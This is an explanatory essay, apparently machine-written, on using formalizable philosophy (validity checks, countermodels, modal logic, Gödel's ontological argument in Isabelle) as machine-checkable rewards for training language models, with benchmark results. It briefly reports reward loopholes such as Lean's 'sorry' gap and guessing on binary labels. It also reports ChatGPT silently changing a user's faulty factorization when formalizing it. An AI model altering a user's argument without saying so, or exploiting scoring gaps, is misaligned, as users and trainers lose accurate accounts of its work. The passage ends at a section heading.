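# Formalizable parts of philosophy as sources of machine-checkable reward

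## What a machine can check in a philosophical argument

A computer program can check part of what makes a philosophical argument good or bad. Once someone has written the argument in a formal language, a program can establish whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the premises contradict one another. A program can also work out what a precisely stated theory of choice recommends in a given case, or what probability a given assumption implies. AI developers can use these checks as training scores because they run without human help, and philosophy otherwise offers few clear scores.

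In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a symbolic language so exact that two philosophers who disagreed could calculate which of them was right. Computational philosophy today is less ambitious. In *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) define it as the use of mechanized computation to reach philosophical insights that would be difficult or impossible to reach by traditional methods. Their examples are results about possibility and necessity that they found with a computer's help.

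### An argument in three lines

Take a short argument about free will:

- If earlier events completely fix an act, that act is not free.
- Earlier events completely fix every act.
- So no act is free.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The free-will argument is valid because, if earlier events fix every act and no act fixed by earlier events is free, then no act is free.

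A sound argument is valid and has only true premises. Philosophers have long disputed whether the free-will argument is sound. Compatibilists hold that an act can be free even though earlier events fix it, so they reject the first premise. Someone who thinks chance plays a part in human action rejects the claim that earlier events fix every act. Neither objection affects the argument's validity.

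Premises are consistent if they can all be true together. The two premises about free will are consistent, since one can describe a world in which earlier events fix everything and nobody acts freely. They are inconsistent with the claim that some act is free, although many people find each of the three claims plausible on its own. An argument is valid exactly when its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion.

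A computer cannot apply these tests to English sentences directly. Someone has to produce a formalization, a translation of the argument into a formal language. In Lean, a language that many mathematicians now use, the free-will argument and its proof take five lines:

```
example (Act : Type) (Fixed Free : Act → Prop)
    (p1 : ∀ x, Fixed x → ¬ Free x)
    (p2 : ∀ x, Fixed x) :
    ∀ x, ¬ Free x :=
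  fun x => p1 x (p2 x)
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not". The lines marked p1 and p2 are the premises, the fourth line is the conclusion, and the last line is the proof. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. Proof assistants rest on the Curry–Howard correspondence between logic and computing, which The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes as relating propositions to types and proofs to programs. The proof above is a small program that takes any act x and combines the two premises into a proof that x is not free. Lean reports no error, which means it accepts the proof.

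Now keep the opening line and change the rest:

- If earlier events completely fix an act, that act is not free.
- Earlier events do not completely fix any act.
- So every act is free.

The variant is invalid, though it sounds almost as good. Lean reports an error if given the old proof, because that proof requires x to be fixed and the changed premise implies that it isn't. The error shows only that this proof fails, and another might still work. Showing that no proof exists requires a countermodel, a description of a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

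A model finder is a program that searches for countermodels. For the variant, it can return one with a single act that is neither fixed by earlier events nor free. A random muscle spasm would fit that description. The same kind of program can show that a set of premises is consistent by finding a situation that makes them all true. For the two premises of the valid argument, it can return a world with one act that is fixed and not free. In richer logics than this one, a search for a proof or a countermodel can run on without returning anything.

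### Turning a check into a training score

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to what comes next, so it can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Reinforcement learning uses this variety. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's introduction to training language models, summarizes the cycle as sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the correct answers more likely, and repeating with the same questions. Training may go over a small set of problems hundreds or thousands of times.

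A checkable reward is a training score that a program or a fixed answer key supplies, with no human or other model judging quality. Most of the technical literature calls it a verifiable reward. The idea in *What Broke & Why* (2026) is that a trainer often cannot demonstrate the right path to an answer but can check the answer, so the model can look for the path by trial and error. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the last number from the response, compares it with 77, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a coding task, the program runs the model's code on cases with known answers. If the code should compute Fibonacci numbers, the program might test whether the tenth is 55.

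A common training method, group relative policy optimization, compares a model's answers to the same question. Suppose a model judges the validity of an argument eight times and is right twice. The average score is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those distances. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the distances are zero and the question contributes nothing to training. A trainer therefore needs many problems of varying difficulty, so that there are always some the model gets right only part of the time.

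*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form of the training goal. Put as a quantity to maximize, it is

E[verify(y, y\*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the model's answer, y\* is the reference answer, and the first term is the average score from the checking program. The second term measures how far the model in training, π, has drifted from a fixed reference model, π_ref, and β sets how heavily this drift is penalized. The book lists domains where such training is possible: mathematics, code, games, factual questions with a database to consult, and formal logic, where a proof checker supplies the score. Formal logic is the closest of these to philosophy.

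The blog post *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* points out that when the score depends only on the final answer, a correct answer earns the reward whatever the written reasoning contains. It adds that the reasoning of DeepSeek R1-Zero, a model trained this way, drifted between several languages and was often hard to follow. That may be tolerable in arithmetic, but in philosophy the reasoning is much of what a reader wants. Proof checking is stricter because a proof assistant checks every step of the formal proof, though it does not check any accompanying prose.

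### Why mathematics has scores to spare

Checking a long proof used to be slow human work. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years checking the proof and could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it, according to The Indian Express.

In November 2026 a computer checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in about a day. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's model Claude and published it as a Lean library of 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics,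 ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof the day after he announced it. A small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

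The kernel can check a proof without a human having to understand it, which is what matters for training. The same kernel that accepted 17 million lines can score a student's exercise or a model's thousandth attempt at one. Mathematicians also largely agree on which axioms to start from, so a checked proof from those axioms settles the question for practically everyone.

Philosophers have no such common starting point. Informed people disagree, for example, about whether a person who walks out of a perfect duplicating machine is the same person who walked in. A model can answer that question well or badly, but a program has no agreed answer to check the response against. Even where people agree on the content, quality is hard to score. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where a judge has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. *Reinforcement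 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, concludes that checkable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality and work best as a supplement to human feedback.

### What a program can certify, and what it leaves open

Some philosophical questions do have answers that a program can certify. They fall into four kinds.

| What the program certifies | Example | What comes back |
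|---|---|---|
| A conclusion follows from stated premises | The free-will argument | Lean accepts the proof |
| A set of premises is consistent | The two premises of that argument | A situation with one act, fixed and unfree |
| A named theory has a certain implication for a case | The theory says to save the most lives on average. One act saves 10 people for certain; the other saves 25 with probability one half, and otherwise nobody | The risky act, at 12.5 lives against 10 |
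| An answer matches an agreed key | A logic exercise with the printed answer "invalid" | Match or no match |

The answer key is the weakest of these checks because it is only as reliable as the people who compiled it, and training rewards any mistake they made. With the other kinds of check, anyone can recompute the verdict from the stated rules. A model may also solve a problem correctly and lose the reward because it formatted the answer differently from the key, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If the only possible entries are "valid" and "invalid", a model that guesses at random earns the reward about half the time. It would not do so if it had to produce a proof or a countermodel. Proof checkers have loopholes too. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" lets a file compile with a gap in a proof, so a scoring program has to reject files that use it.

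No check of these four kinds certifies that the premises are true. Here is another argument about free will:

- Every act that flows from the agent's own desires is free.
- Some acts flow from the agent's own desires.
- So some acts are free.

This argument is also valid, and Lean would accept a proof of it just as it accepts the proof that no act is free. The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the four premises is false, but Lean's check doesn't show which. A training run that rewards valid arguments would reward both, without addressing the choice between them, which most philosophers would consider the philosophical part of the work.

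A check also doesn't certify that the formal version matches what the author meant. In the Lean file above, "Free" is a label, and Lean would accept the same proof if it were replaced everywhere with "Purple". Mathematicians face this difficulty too. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* observed before the verification, Lean can confirm that Alpöge's files prove the claim written at the top, but not that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis. However, Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and according to International Business Times, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. No library contains an agreed formal statement of what it means to act freely.

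A formal proof may differ from the written one even when it proves the right theorem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a faulty prose proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 that product is −1 and the original expression is 1. When a user asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the user's argument is still wrong. This would be a serious failure in philosophy, where the argument on the page is usually what is being examined. A formalization is called faithful if it keeps the content and intent of the original, and Lean has no test for this.

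The four existing kinds of check cover real philosophical skills. A model that reliably noticed invalid steps and hidden contradictions, and could say what a theory implies for an awkward case, would do better than many human readers of philosophy. Lambert reports that gains from training with machine-checkable rewards extend to questions and some domains the model has never seen. But his evidence comes mainly from mathematics and code, and it is an open question whether practice on formal arguments would also improve how a model handles the far larger body of philosophy that nobody has formalized.

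## Validity: logic as a source of right and wrong answers

Training a model to judge validity takes many arguments that are known for certain to be valid or invalid. Textbooks have too few exercises, so researchers write programs that generate the arguments. Such a program either derives a conclusion from premises by the rules of logic, or generates premises and a conclusion first and then determines how they are logically related.

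### Generating problems with certain answers

A program that works forward starts from premises such as "Every whale is a mammal" and "Moby is a whale", applies a rule, and gets "Moby is a mammal". It can then combine that result with another premise and continue for as many steps as the trainer wants. The final argument is valid because every step follows a rule. Sileo (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets with Context-Sensitive Declarative Grammars*, describes three problem collections built this way (RuleTaker, LogicNLI and FLD) and finds two weaknesses. First, one rule can undo another, as when a program joins two statements with "and" and then splits them again, so a long proof may establish nothing new. In the ProofWriter collection, Sileo found problems supposedly five steps deep whose conclusion simply repeated a premise. Second, forward derivation yields no unrelated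 conclusions, so the programmer has to produce those separately, which skews the sample.

Sileo's own program randomly generates between 1 and 32 premises and one hypothesis, writing each sentence in both English and logical notation. It then passes the problem to Vampire, an automated theorem prover, which searches for proofs itself, unlike a proof assistant. The label is "entailment" if the premises contradict the denial of the hypothesis, "contradiction" if they contradict the hypothesis, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, the premises "Everyone who is happy is rich; Mary is rich" and the hypothesis "Mary is happy" are labeled "neutral". Sileo excludes premises that contradict each other, since everything follows from them and both "entailment" and "contradiction" would apply.

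Random sentences are seldom logically related, so neutral problems outnumbered the rest by about ten to one. Many were also easy to identify without any logic, so Sileo trained a simple classifier to guess the label from counts of the logical words alone, then discarded the neutral problems it guessed most confidently. *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (2018) used a stricter control, arranging formulas in groups of four so that each formula appears in one entailment that holds and one that fails. A model therefore cannot score well using only one of the two formulas in a problem.

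### One inference, proved and refuted

Modal logic is the logic of necessity and possibility, and much of metaphysics uses it, including Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Whether the inference from "necessarily p" to "necessarily necessarily p" is valid depends on what necessity is like.

The standard account uses possible worlds. One world is accessible from another if it counts as possible from that other world. "Necessarily p", written □p, is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it. "Necessarily necessarily p", or □□p, is true at a world if p is true at every world reachable from it in two steps.

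Suppose that accessibility is transitive, so that any world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one. If p is true at every world one step away, it is then true at every world two steps away, and the inference is valid. In Lean, the proof is one line:

```
example (World : Type) (R : World → World → Prop) (p : World → Prop)
    (tr : ∀ x y z, R x y → R y z → R x z) (w : World)
    (nec : ∀ v, R w v → p v) :
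    ∀ v, R w v → ∀ u, R v u → p u :=
  fun v wv u vu => nec u (tr w v u wv vu)
```

Here R x y means that y is accessible from x. The line marked tr states transitivity, and nec states that p is necessary at w.

The inference from □p to □□p fails without transitivity. Andrieu and Sileo (2026) give a countermodel in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* with three worlds, 0, 1 and 2. Every world is accessible from itself, 0 and 1 are accessible from each other, and so are 1 and 2, but 2 is not accessible from 0. Let p be true at 0 and 1 and false at 2. Only 0 and 1 are accessible from 0, and p is true at both, so □p is true at 0. World 2 is accessible from 1, and p is false at 2, so □p is false at 1. Since 1 is accessible from 0, □□p is false at 0, although □p is true there.

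Logicians have names for the systems that result from different rules about accessibility:

| System | Rule on accessibility | Does □□p follow from □p? |
|---|---|---|
| K | None | No |
| T | Every world accesses itself | No |
| B | As T, and access runs in both directions | No |
| S4 | As T, and access is transitive | Yes |
| S5 | All of these rules | Yes |

The three-world countermodel meets the conditions of K, T and B, so it shows that the inference is invalid in all three systems. A countermodel for T or B needs at least three worlds, because a reflexive accessibility relation on fewer than three worlds is always transitive.

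Andrieu and Sileo generated hundreds of modal problems and ran two provers, Vampire and Leo-III, on each. Leo-III mostly proved the valid cases, and Vampire mostly found countermodels to the invalid ones. Of the 1,600 verdicts they kept, both provers agreed on 727, and on the other 873 only one gave a definite answer. They discarded 15 candidates on which the search ran out of time, and never treated failure to find a proof as a sign of invalidity.

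### When a search finds nothing

How often a search fails depends on the logic. Propositional logic, which deals only with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not", is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether an argument is valid. The program checks every combination of true and false for the basic statements, looking for one that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. With n basic statements there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 20 statements give 1,048,576. The number grows quickly, but it is always finite, so the search always ends.

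The five modal systems in the table are also decidable in their propositional form. If a formula is invalid in one of them, it fails in some model with at most 2ⁿ worlds, where n is the number of formulas it contains, including itself. "If □p then □□p" contains four (p, □p, □□p and the whole), so 16 worlds are enough. There are still too many models to search by brute force, because the accessibility arrows among 16 worlds can be drawn in 2²⁵⁶ ways. *GPU-Accelerated Search and Certification of Bounded Indistinguishability in Finite Kripke Semantics* (2026) reports an exhaustive search of models with up to five worlds. Most invalid formulas already failed in models with one or two worlds. In K, only two formulas had no counterexample, and both are known to be valid. In S5, 553 had no counterexample, but a search of small models does not prove them valid.

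First-order logic adds "every" and "some", as in the free-will argument of the previous section. Lee, Liaw and Yogatama (2025), in *FOL-TRACES*, describe its position: an algorithm can confirm any valid formula but cannot always disprove an invalid one. This argument shows why:

- Every event has a cause.
- Whatever causes a cause of an event also causes that event.
- So some event causes itself.

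The argument is invalid. In a chain of events with no beginning, where every event is caused by all the earlier ones and by nothing else, both premises are true and no event causes itself. A finite chain can't be a counterexample. If there are finitely many events, tracing causes backwards must eventually lead to an event already visited, and the second premise then makes that event a cause of itself. A model finder that tries one event, then two, then three will therefore never stop.

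A person or a language model that works out the answer can still describe the endless chain. One example is the integers, with "is less than" in place of "causes". Lean can check a proof that this interpretation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so a machine can check a countermodel that its own search would never have reached. However, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can sort all first-order arguments into valid and invalid.

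Higher-order logic also allows statements about all properties, such as "Napoleon had every property that makes a great general". Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that, on the standard interpretation of higher-order logic, no proof system a computer can check will prove every valid argument. For any such system, some valid arguments therefore have neither a proof in the system nor a countermodel. Higher-order provers can still be useful for short problems. Andrieu and Sileo translated all their modal problems into higher-order logic and lost very few to timeouts.

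### What this does to a reward

One shortcut for scoring validity, marking an argument invalid if a prover finds no proof within a minute, would mislabel some valid arguments with hard proofs. A model that called one of these arguments valid would get less reward than if it had answered wrongly, so training would make the correct answer less likely. This would mainly affect difficult arguments, where a model that outperforms the prover would lose reward for doing so.

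A trainer who discards unresolved problems avoids this, but the remaining set favours problems that are easy for the prover. *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem* (2025) takes its labels from Vampire, so it claims certainty only "up to Vampire timeouts". Another remedy is to restrict the language. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) built problems of 15 to 30 sentences from simple English templates, and Vampire resolved every one.

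Many logic exercises have a third possible answer, "unknown", for claims that the premises neither prove nor disprove. Establishing this answer requires two countermodels, one in which the premises are true and the claim is false, and another in which the premises and the claim are all true. Awarding it merely because the prover can establish neither the claim nor its denial is a mistake. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman (2026), in *Formalizing Formal Semantics*, warn that failing to find a proof shows neither falsehood nor neutrality, and that a countermodel to a claim does not prove the opposite claim.

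*VeriLogic* (2026) uses a reinforcement learning method that rewards checked proofs of a claim or its negation. An "unknown" verdict earns no proof reward, and the program only compares it with the answer key and the model's own final answer. This scoring is honest, but it requires an answer key from another source.

A trainer can also ask the model to support its verdict with a countermodel or a proof. Checking the three-world countermodel above takes a handful of steps, however long it took to find. For valid arguments, *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) requires the model to give each step's conclusion, the earlier lines it depends on and the single rule of logic that justifies it. A program can then reject a correct verdict that rests on a bad step, whereas scoring only the final answer would reward it.

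### Two designs for unlimited data

FOL-Traces, a dataset by Lee and colleagues, shows how much material a program can produce. Its main training set has 7.4 million examples and about 3.5 billion tokens (word fragments). A program builds a random formula and simplifies it one step at a time with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A language model then replaces the letters with meaningful terms. For example, it turns the rule "if neither α nor β is true, then both are false" into a statement about a day that is neither sunny nor breezy.

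Although the name refers to first-order logic, the random generator combines formulas using only "and", "or", "not" and "if", never "every" or "some". The generated formulas therefore have the structure of propositional logic, so checking always ends and verifying millions of steps is much easier. Each step requires only replacing a formula with an equivalent one, a narrower skill than judging whether a conclusion follows from several premises.

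Lee and colleagues used the data mainly to test models. Five open models from the Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 families averaged 45.7% at filling in masked parts of a formula and about 27% at completing the last two steps of a chain. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 76% on the masked parts. These models were small even in 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

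*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) describes a more varied generator, which covers first-order logic, planning, causal reasoning and other formal subjects. Its difficulty is adjustable, and external programs check the answers. A later paper on the same project, *Reasoning Core* (2026), tested the data in ordinary training on text and left reinforcement learning to future work.

The Logos project comes closer to philosophy. Logos Laboratories' *The Technology* describes a formal language with operators for necessity, for past and future, and for counterfactuals ("if the match had been struck, it would have lit"). Optional extensions cover belief, obligation, permission and preference. The developers plan to check every inference in two ways. A proof checker written in Lean would look for a proof, and a model checker would look for a countermodel using Z3, a program that searches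 for values meeting a list of constraints. Each proof would serve as a positive training signal, and each countermodel as a corrective one. In *Interpreted and Verified Reasoning for Trustworthy AI*, the developers claim that the two checkers together could generate unlimited training data without human annotation.

The developers report that the model checker is available as a Python package and that the proof checker is still in progress. About 60% of the proofs that the proof checker's rules never lead from truth to falsehood are complete. Until the rest are finished, a certificate from the proof checker shows that an inference follows the rules, but not always that the rules themselves preserve truth. A third program, which would translate English into the formal language, is only planned. Neither document reports a result from training a model on these signals, so the reward is still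 a proposal with no evidence of its effect.

The plan also covers the operators whose logic philosophers dispute most. If the developers' rules for counterfactuals or obligation are wrong, the system will generate an unlimited number of wrong answers and certify them as correct.

### Choosing a logic

Even the inference from □p to □□p raises this problem. Suppose a table could have been made from slightly different wood but not from completely different wood. A series of small changes can lead to completely different wood, so a world possible from a nearby world may not be possible from ours. A philosopher who accepts this has a reason to reject transitivity, and therefore the inference. Lean can prove that the inference holds in S4 but not that S4 is the right logic for tables.

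The word "if" causes more trouble because it appears in almost every argument. Formal logic usually treats "if p then q" as the material conditional, which is true whenever p is false or q is true. According to Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally regard this as a poor account of the English word. On that reading, "No student will fail if she studies hard" implies that every student will study hard. The material reading also makes some bad inferences valid:

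- If the match is struck, it will light. So if the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light.
- If it's raining, it's not raining hard. So if it's raining hard, it's not raining.

Most theorists reject both. A reward that used Lean's ordinary "if" to score English arguments would mark them valid.

The most surprising dispute is over modus ponens, one of the most basic rules of logic, which lets you infer q from "if p then q" and p. The philosopher Vann McGee proposed a counterexample in 1985, and Holliday and colleagues give a version about basketball. The Lakers, Warriors and Celtics are the only teams left in a tournament. The Lakers are far ahead and the Celtics are heavy underdogs.

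- If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.
- The Warriors won't win.
- So if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.

Suppose the Lakers have a 70% chance of winning, the Warriors 25% and the Celtics 5%. The first premise is certain, since only three teams remain. The second has a probability of 75%. But if the Lakers don't win, the Warriors probably will, and the chance that the Celtics win is only 5 in 30, or about 17%. A valid argument with one certain premise should have a conclusion at least as probable as the other premise, but this conclusion is much less probable.

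Lean accepts the argument without difficulty:

```
example (Warriors Lakers Celtics : Prop)
    (p1 : ¬ Warriors → (¬ Lakers → Celtics))
    (p2 : ¬ Warriors) :
    ¬ Lakers → Celtics :=
  p1 p2
```

In Lean the conclusion amounts to "the Lakers or the Celtics will win", which has a probability of 75%, the same as the second premise. So the formal argument is fine, and the dispute is about whether it means the same as the English one.

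Philosophers still disagree about what the example shows. Some conclude that modus ponens fails when the conclusion is itself a conditional. Others keep the rule and hold that the conditional about the Lakers losing changes meaning. In the first premise it covers only outcomes where the Warriors have already lost, but in the conclusion it covers all outcomes. Holliday and colleagues take no side, but note that people generally reject the inference.

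A trainer who scores this argument has to either take a side or leave it out. Sileo's generator leaves out such cases by never placing one conditional inside another, or a conditional under a negation. Andrieu and Sileo state the rules of the logic in each problem and ask only what follows under those rules. That question has a definite answer, even for people who think the stated logic is the wrong one for necessity.

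### How language models do

Holliday and colleagues tested 29 language models in 2024 on inferences with "if", "must" and "might", including versions with made-up words, which a model could not answer from general knowledge. Guessing earns 50% on the undisputed inferences, and the best model answering directly, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 89.5%. Most models improved when they wrote out their reasoning. Almost all the models accepted the plainly fallacious inference from "the keys must be upstairs or downstairs" to "either the keys must be upstairs or they must be downstairs".

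The models largely agreed with people about the soaked match and the hard rain. Those answers would have been wrong under an answer key based on the material conditional. However, the models that did best elsewhere accepted the inference in McGee's case when they answered directly, and most still accepted it at high rates after reasoning.

Many also contradicted themselves. They were told that if Mary attended a wedding, Sue must have attended, and that it is false that Sue must have attended. They concluded that Mary did not attend. They rejected the same conclusion when the second premise said that Sue might not have attended, although elsewhere they treated "not must" and "might not" as equivalent. A trainer could penalize this contradiction even where philosophers disagree about the logic, because detecting it doesn't require deciding whether the argument is valid.

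Models still made errors of this kind in 2025. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and gives this inference as an example of their mistakes: anyone who wants to drive must have a licence, you don't want to drive, so you aren't obliged to have one. The conclusion doesn't follow, because you might be obliged to have one for some other reason.

The results from 2026 depend heavily on how researchers ask their questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about "probably", "might" and "must". Each model's score was its accuracy on questions where "yes" is right or on those where "no" is right, whichever was lower. Only 9 models beat the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57% and GPT-5.4-mini 45.5%.

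Those figures make the strong models look worse than they are. Half the questions are negated, and some of these, such as "Does it not follow that...?", are ambiguous because "yes" can mean that it does follow. On the questions without negation, Opus 4.7 correctly judged 89% of the valid inferences and 87% of the invalid ones. Hasan and colleagues also switched off written reasoning wherever they could.

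Their answer key has an error that a model finder would have caught. They define "probably" as a probability of at least one half, and list as valid the inference from "probably p" to "not probably not p". A fair coin is a countermodel because heads and tails each have a probability of one half. On their definition, the coin will probably land heads and will probably not land heads.

Andrieu and Sileo's test, whose labels come from provers, is the better evidence on modal logic. They asked each question twice with the same premises and conclusion, but changed a rule about accessibility between worlds, or about which objects exist in each world, so that the right answer changed. A pair counted only if the model got both versions right. On the 160 pairs of their main test, random answers would score 25%, and a strategy that looked only at the rule could reach 50%. Answering directly, DeepSeek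 V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 scored between 2.5% and 25%, mostly because they gave the same answer under both rules. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65%, and most of its failures were missing or unreadable answers. When both answers in a pair were readable, it got the pair right 90% of the time.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on the same questions rose from 4.4% to 88.1% when its reasoning mode let it work through the problem before answering. GPT-5.6 Luna's score on a larger set of questions about accessibility rose from 18% to 64% with a medium reasoning setting. Andrieu and Sileo did not test Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on. Written reasoning can still contain errors. In an earlier trial, GPT-4.1 defended an inference that needs transitivity by arguing that every world accesses itself.

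These problems are short, and every invalid case in the main test has a countermodel with two or three worlds. A model that gets nearly all of them right has little left to learn from them. Trainers would need longer arguments, but provers are more likely to run out of time on those.

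## Consistency and consequence: machine-checked ontological arguments

An ontological argument is an attempt to prove that God exists from definitions and general principles, without observing the world. Anselm of Canterbury published the best-known one in the eleventh century, and Descartes and Leibniz later proposed their own. The logician Kurt Gödel worked on a version for decades and wrote it in modal logic. His argument is much longer than the exercises in the previous section. Philosophers had studied it for many years before it was checked by computer, but the checks still revealed things they had missed, including a contradiction in Gödel's own axioms.

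### The argument in Dana Scott's version

In spring 1970 Gödel showed a sketch of his ontological argument to the logician Dana Scott in confidence, so that it would survive if he died. Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar, and word spread. *Notes on Gödel’s and Scott’s variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025), according to which Scott is still embarrassed about this, sets out both versions in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

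The argument has one undefined term, "positive", which applies to properties. Five axioms restrict which properties can be positive. One property entails another if, at every accessible world, everything that has the first also has the second.

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive | ¬P(φ) ↔ P(∼φ) |
| A2 | Whatever a positive property entails is positive | P(φ) ∧ □∀x(φx → ψx) → P(ψ) |
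| God-like | Having every positive property | Gx ≡ ∀φ(P(φ) → φx) |
| A3 | Being God-like is positive | P(G) |
| A4 | A positive property is necessarily positive | P(φ) → □P(φ) |
| Essence | A property that a being has and that entails all its properties | φ Ess x ≡ φx ∧ ∀ψ(ψx → □∀y(φy → ψy)) |
| Necessary existence | Each of the being's essences necessarily has an instance | NE x ≡ ∀φ(φ Ess x → □∃y φy) |
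| A5 | Necessary existence is positive | P(NE) |

The proof first shows that every positive property could have an instance. If some positive property could not, it would entail every property, because no possible world would contain a thing that had it and lacked some other property. It would therefore entail its own negation, which would then be positive by A2, but A1 rules out a property and its negation both being positive. Since being God-like is positive (A3), a God-like being is possible.

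Next, being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Any property a God-like being has, such as wisdom, must be positive, because otherwise its negation would be positive and the being would lack the property. By A4, the property is also positive at every accessible world, so anything God-like at those worlds has it too.

A God-like being also has necessary existence, because A5 makes that property positive. Each of its essences therefore necessarily has an instance, and being God-like is one of those essences. So if a world contains a God-like being, every world accessible from it contains one too.

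Since a God-like being is possible, some world v accessible from ours contains one. Every world accessible from v also contains one. If access runs in both directions, our world is accessible from v, so our world contains a God-like being. Then every world accessible from ours contains one too, which means that a God-like being necessarily exists.

### Turning modal logic into ordinary logic

Gödel's argument combines necessity with statements about all properties, so it needs higher-order modal logic. Most automated provers cannot handle that logic directly. Christoph Benzmüller and Lawrence Paulson developed a way to translate it into ordinary higher-order logic, which Isabelle/HOL and several automated provers can handle. Kirchner and colleagues call this kind of translation a shallow semantic embedding.

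The translation treats a modal sentence as a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. A property becomes a function that takes a thing and a world. Every modal symbol then has a definition in ordinary logic:

| Modal expression | Translation |
|---|---|
| Not p | λw. ¬(p w) |
| Necessarily p | λw. ∀v. (w r v → p v) |
| Possibly p | λw. ∃v. (w r v ∧ p v) |
| Everything that exists is F | λw. ∀x. (x@w → F x w) |
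| p is valid | ∀w. p w |

Here λw introduces a function of the world w, "w r v" means that v is accessible from w, and "x@w" means that x exists at w. Once Isabelle unfolds the definitions, the claim that everything is necessarily F becomes a statement about worlds and things with no modal symbols, so an ordinary prover can work on it.

Some logics assume that at least one thing exists, which matters in an argument about God. With the existence symbol "x@w" in the definition, a world can be empty, so the proof cannot establish that a being exists from the notation alone. Benzmüller and Scott's main results also held when they tested versions in which "every" and "some" cover all possible things, and versions that mix the two readings.

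The conditions on the accessibility relation r are separate axioms, so a researcher can rerun the argument in another logic, such as K instead of S5, by changing a few lines.

Two of Isabelle's tools do most of the searching for proofs and models. Sledgehammer sends a problem to several external provers, and Isabelle then tries to rebuild any proof they report using methods it trusts. Nitpick looks for models and countermodels. Since no proof system is complete for higher-order logic on its standard interpretation, the external provers use Leon Henkin's interpretation, which allows additional models and does have complete proof systems. Any argument that is valid on Henkin's interpretation is also valid on the standard one.

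### How much logic the argument needs

Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel-Paleo verified by computer in 2014 that the conclusion of Scott's version follows from its axioms. They also used Nitpick to show that the axioms are consistent, by finding a model with one world and one being, which is God-like. A learner could be scored on proving the conclusion and on describing a situation that makes all the premises true.

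The argument usually appears in S5, but the proof uses only one rule on accessibility, symmetry, in the step back from v to our world. The logic with that rule alone is called KB, and it is weaker than system B in the previous section, which also requires every world to access itself. Since the proof doesn't use transitivity, philosophers who reject that rule because of cases like the wooden table cannot reject Gödel's argument on the same ground.

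In K, the argument fails at the last step. Nitpick's countermodel has two worlds, each accessible from itself. World 1 is also accessible from world 2, but not the reverse. There is one being, which exists and is God-like only in world 1. All five axioms are true at both worlds, but world 2 is accessible from itself and has no God-like being, so it is false at world 2 that a God-like being necessarily exists. Accessibility in this model is also transitive, so the model refutes the argument in S4 too.

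These results suggest a task in which the learner weakens the logic as far as possible. A full answer would contain a proof in the weakened logic and a countermodel in an even weaker one. The grader would have to avoid some questions that are still open. For example, nobody has found a proof or a countermodel in S4 when Gödel's own axiom about combining positive properties replaces A3 and the definition of essence is corrected, and Benzmüller and Scott list this case as open.

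### The clause Gödel left out

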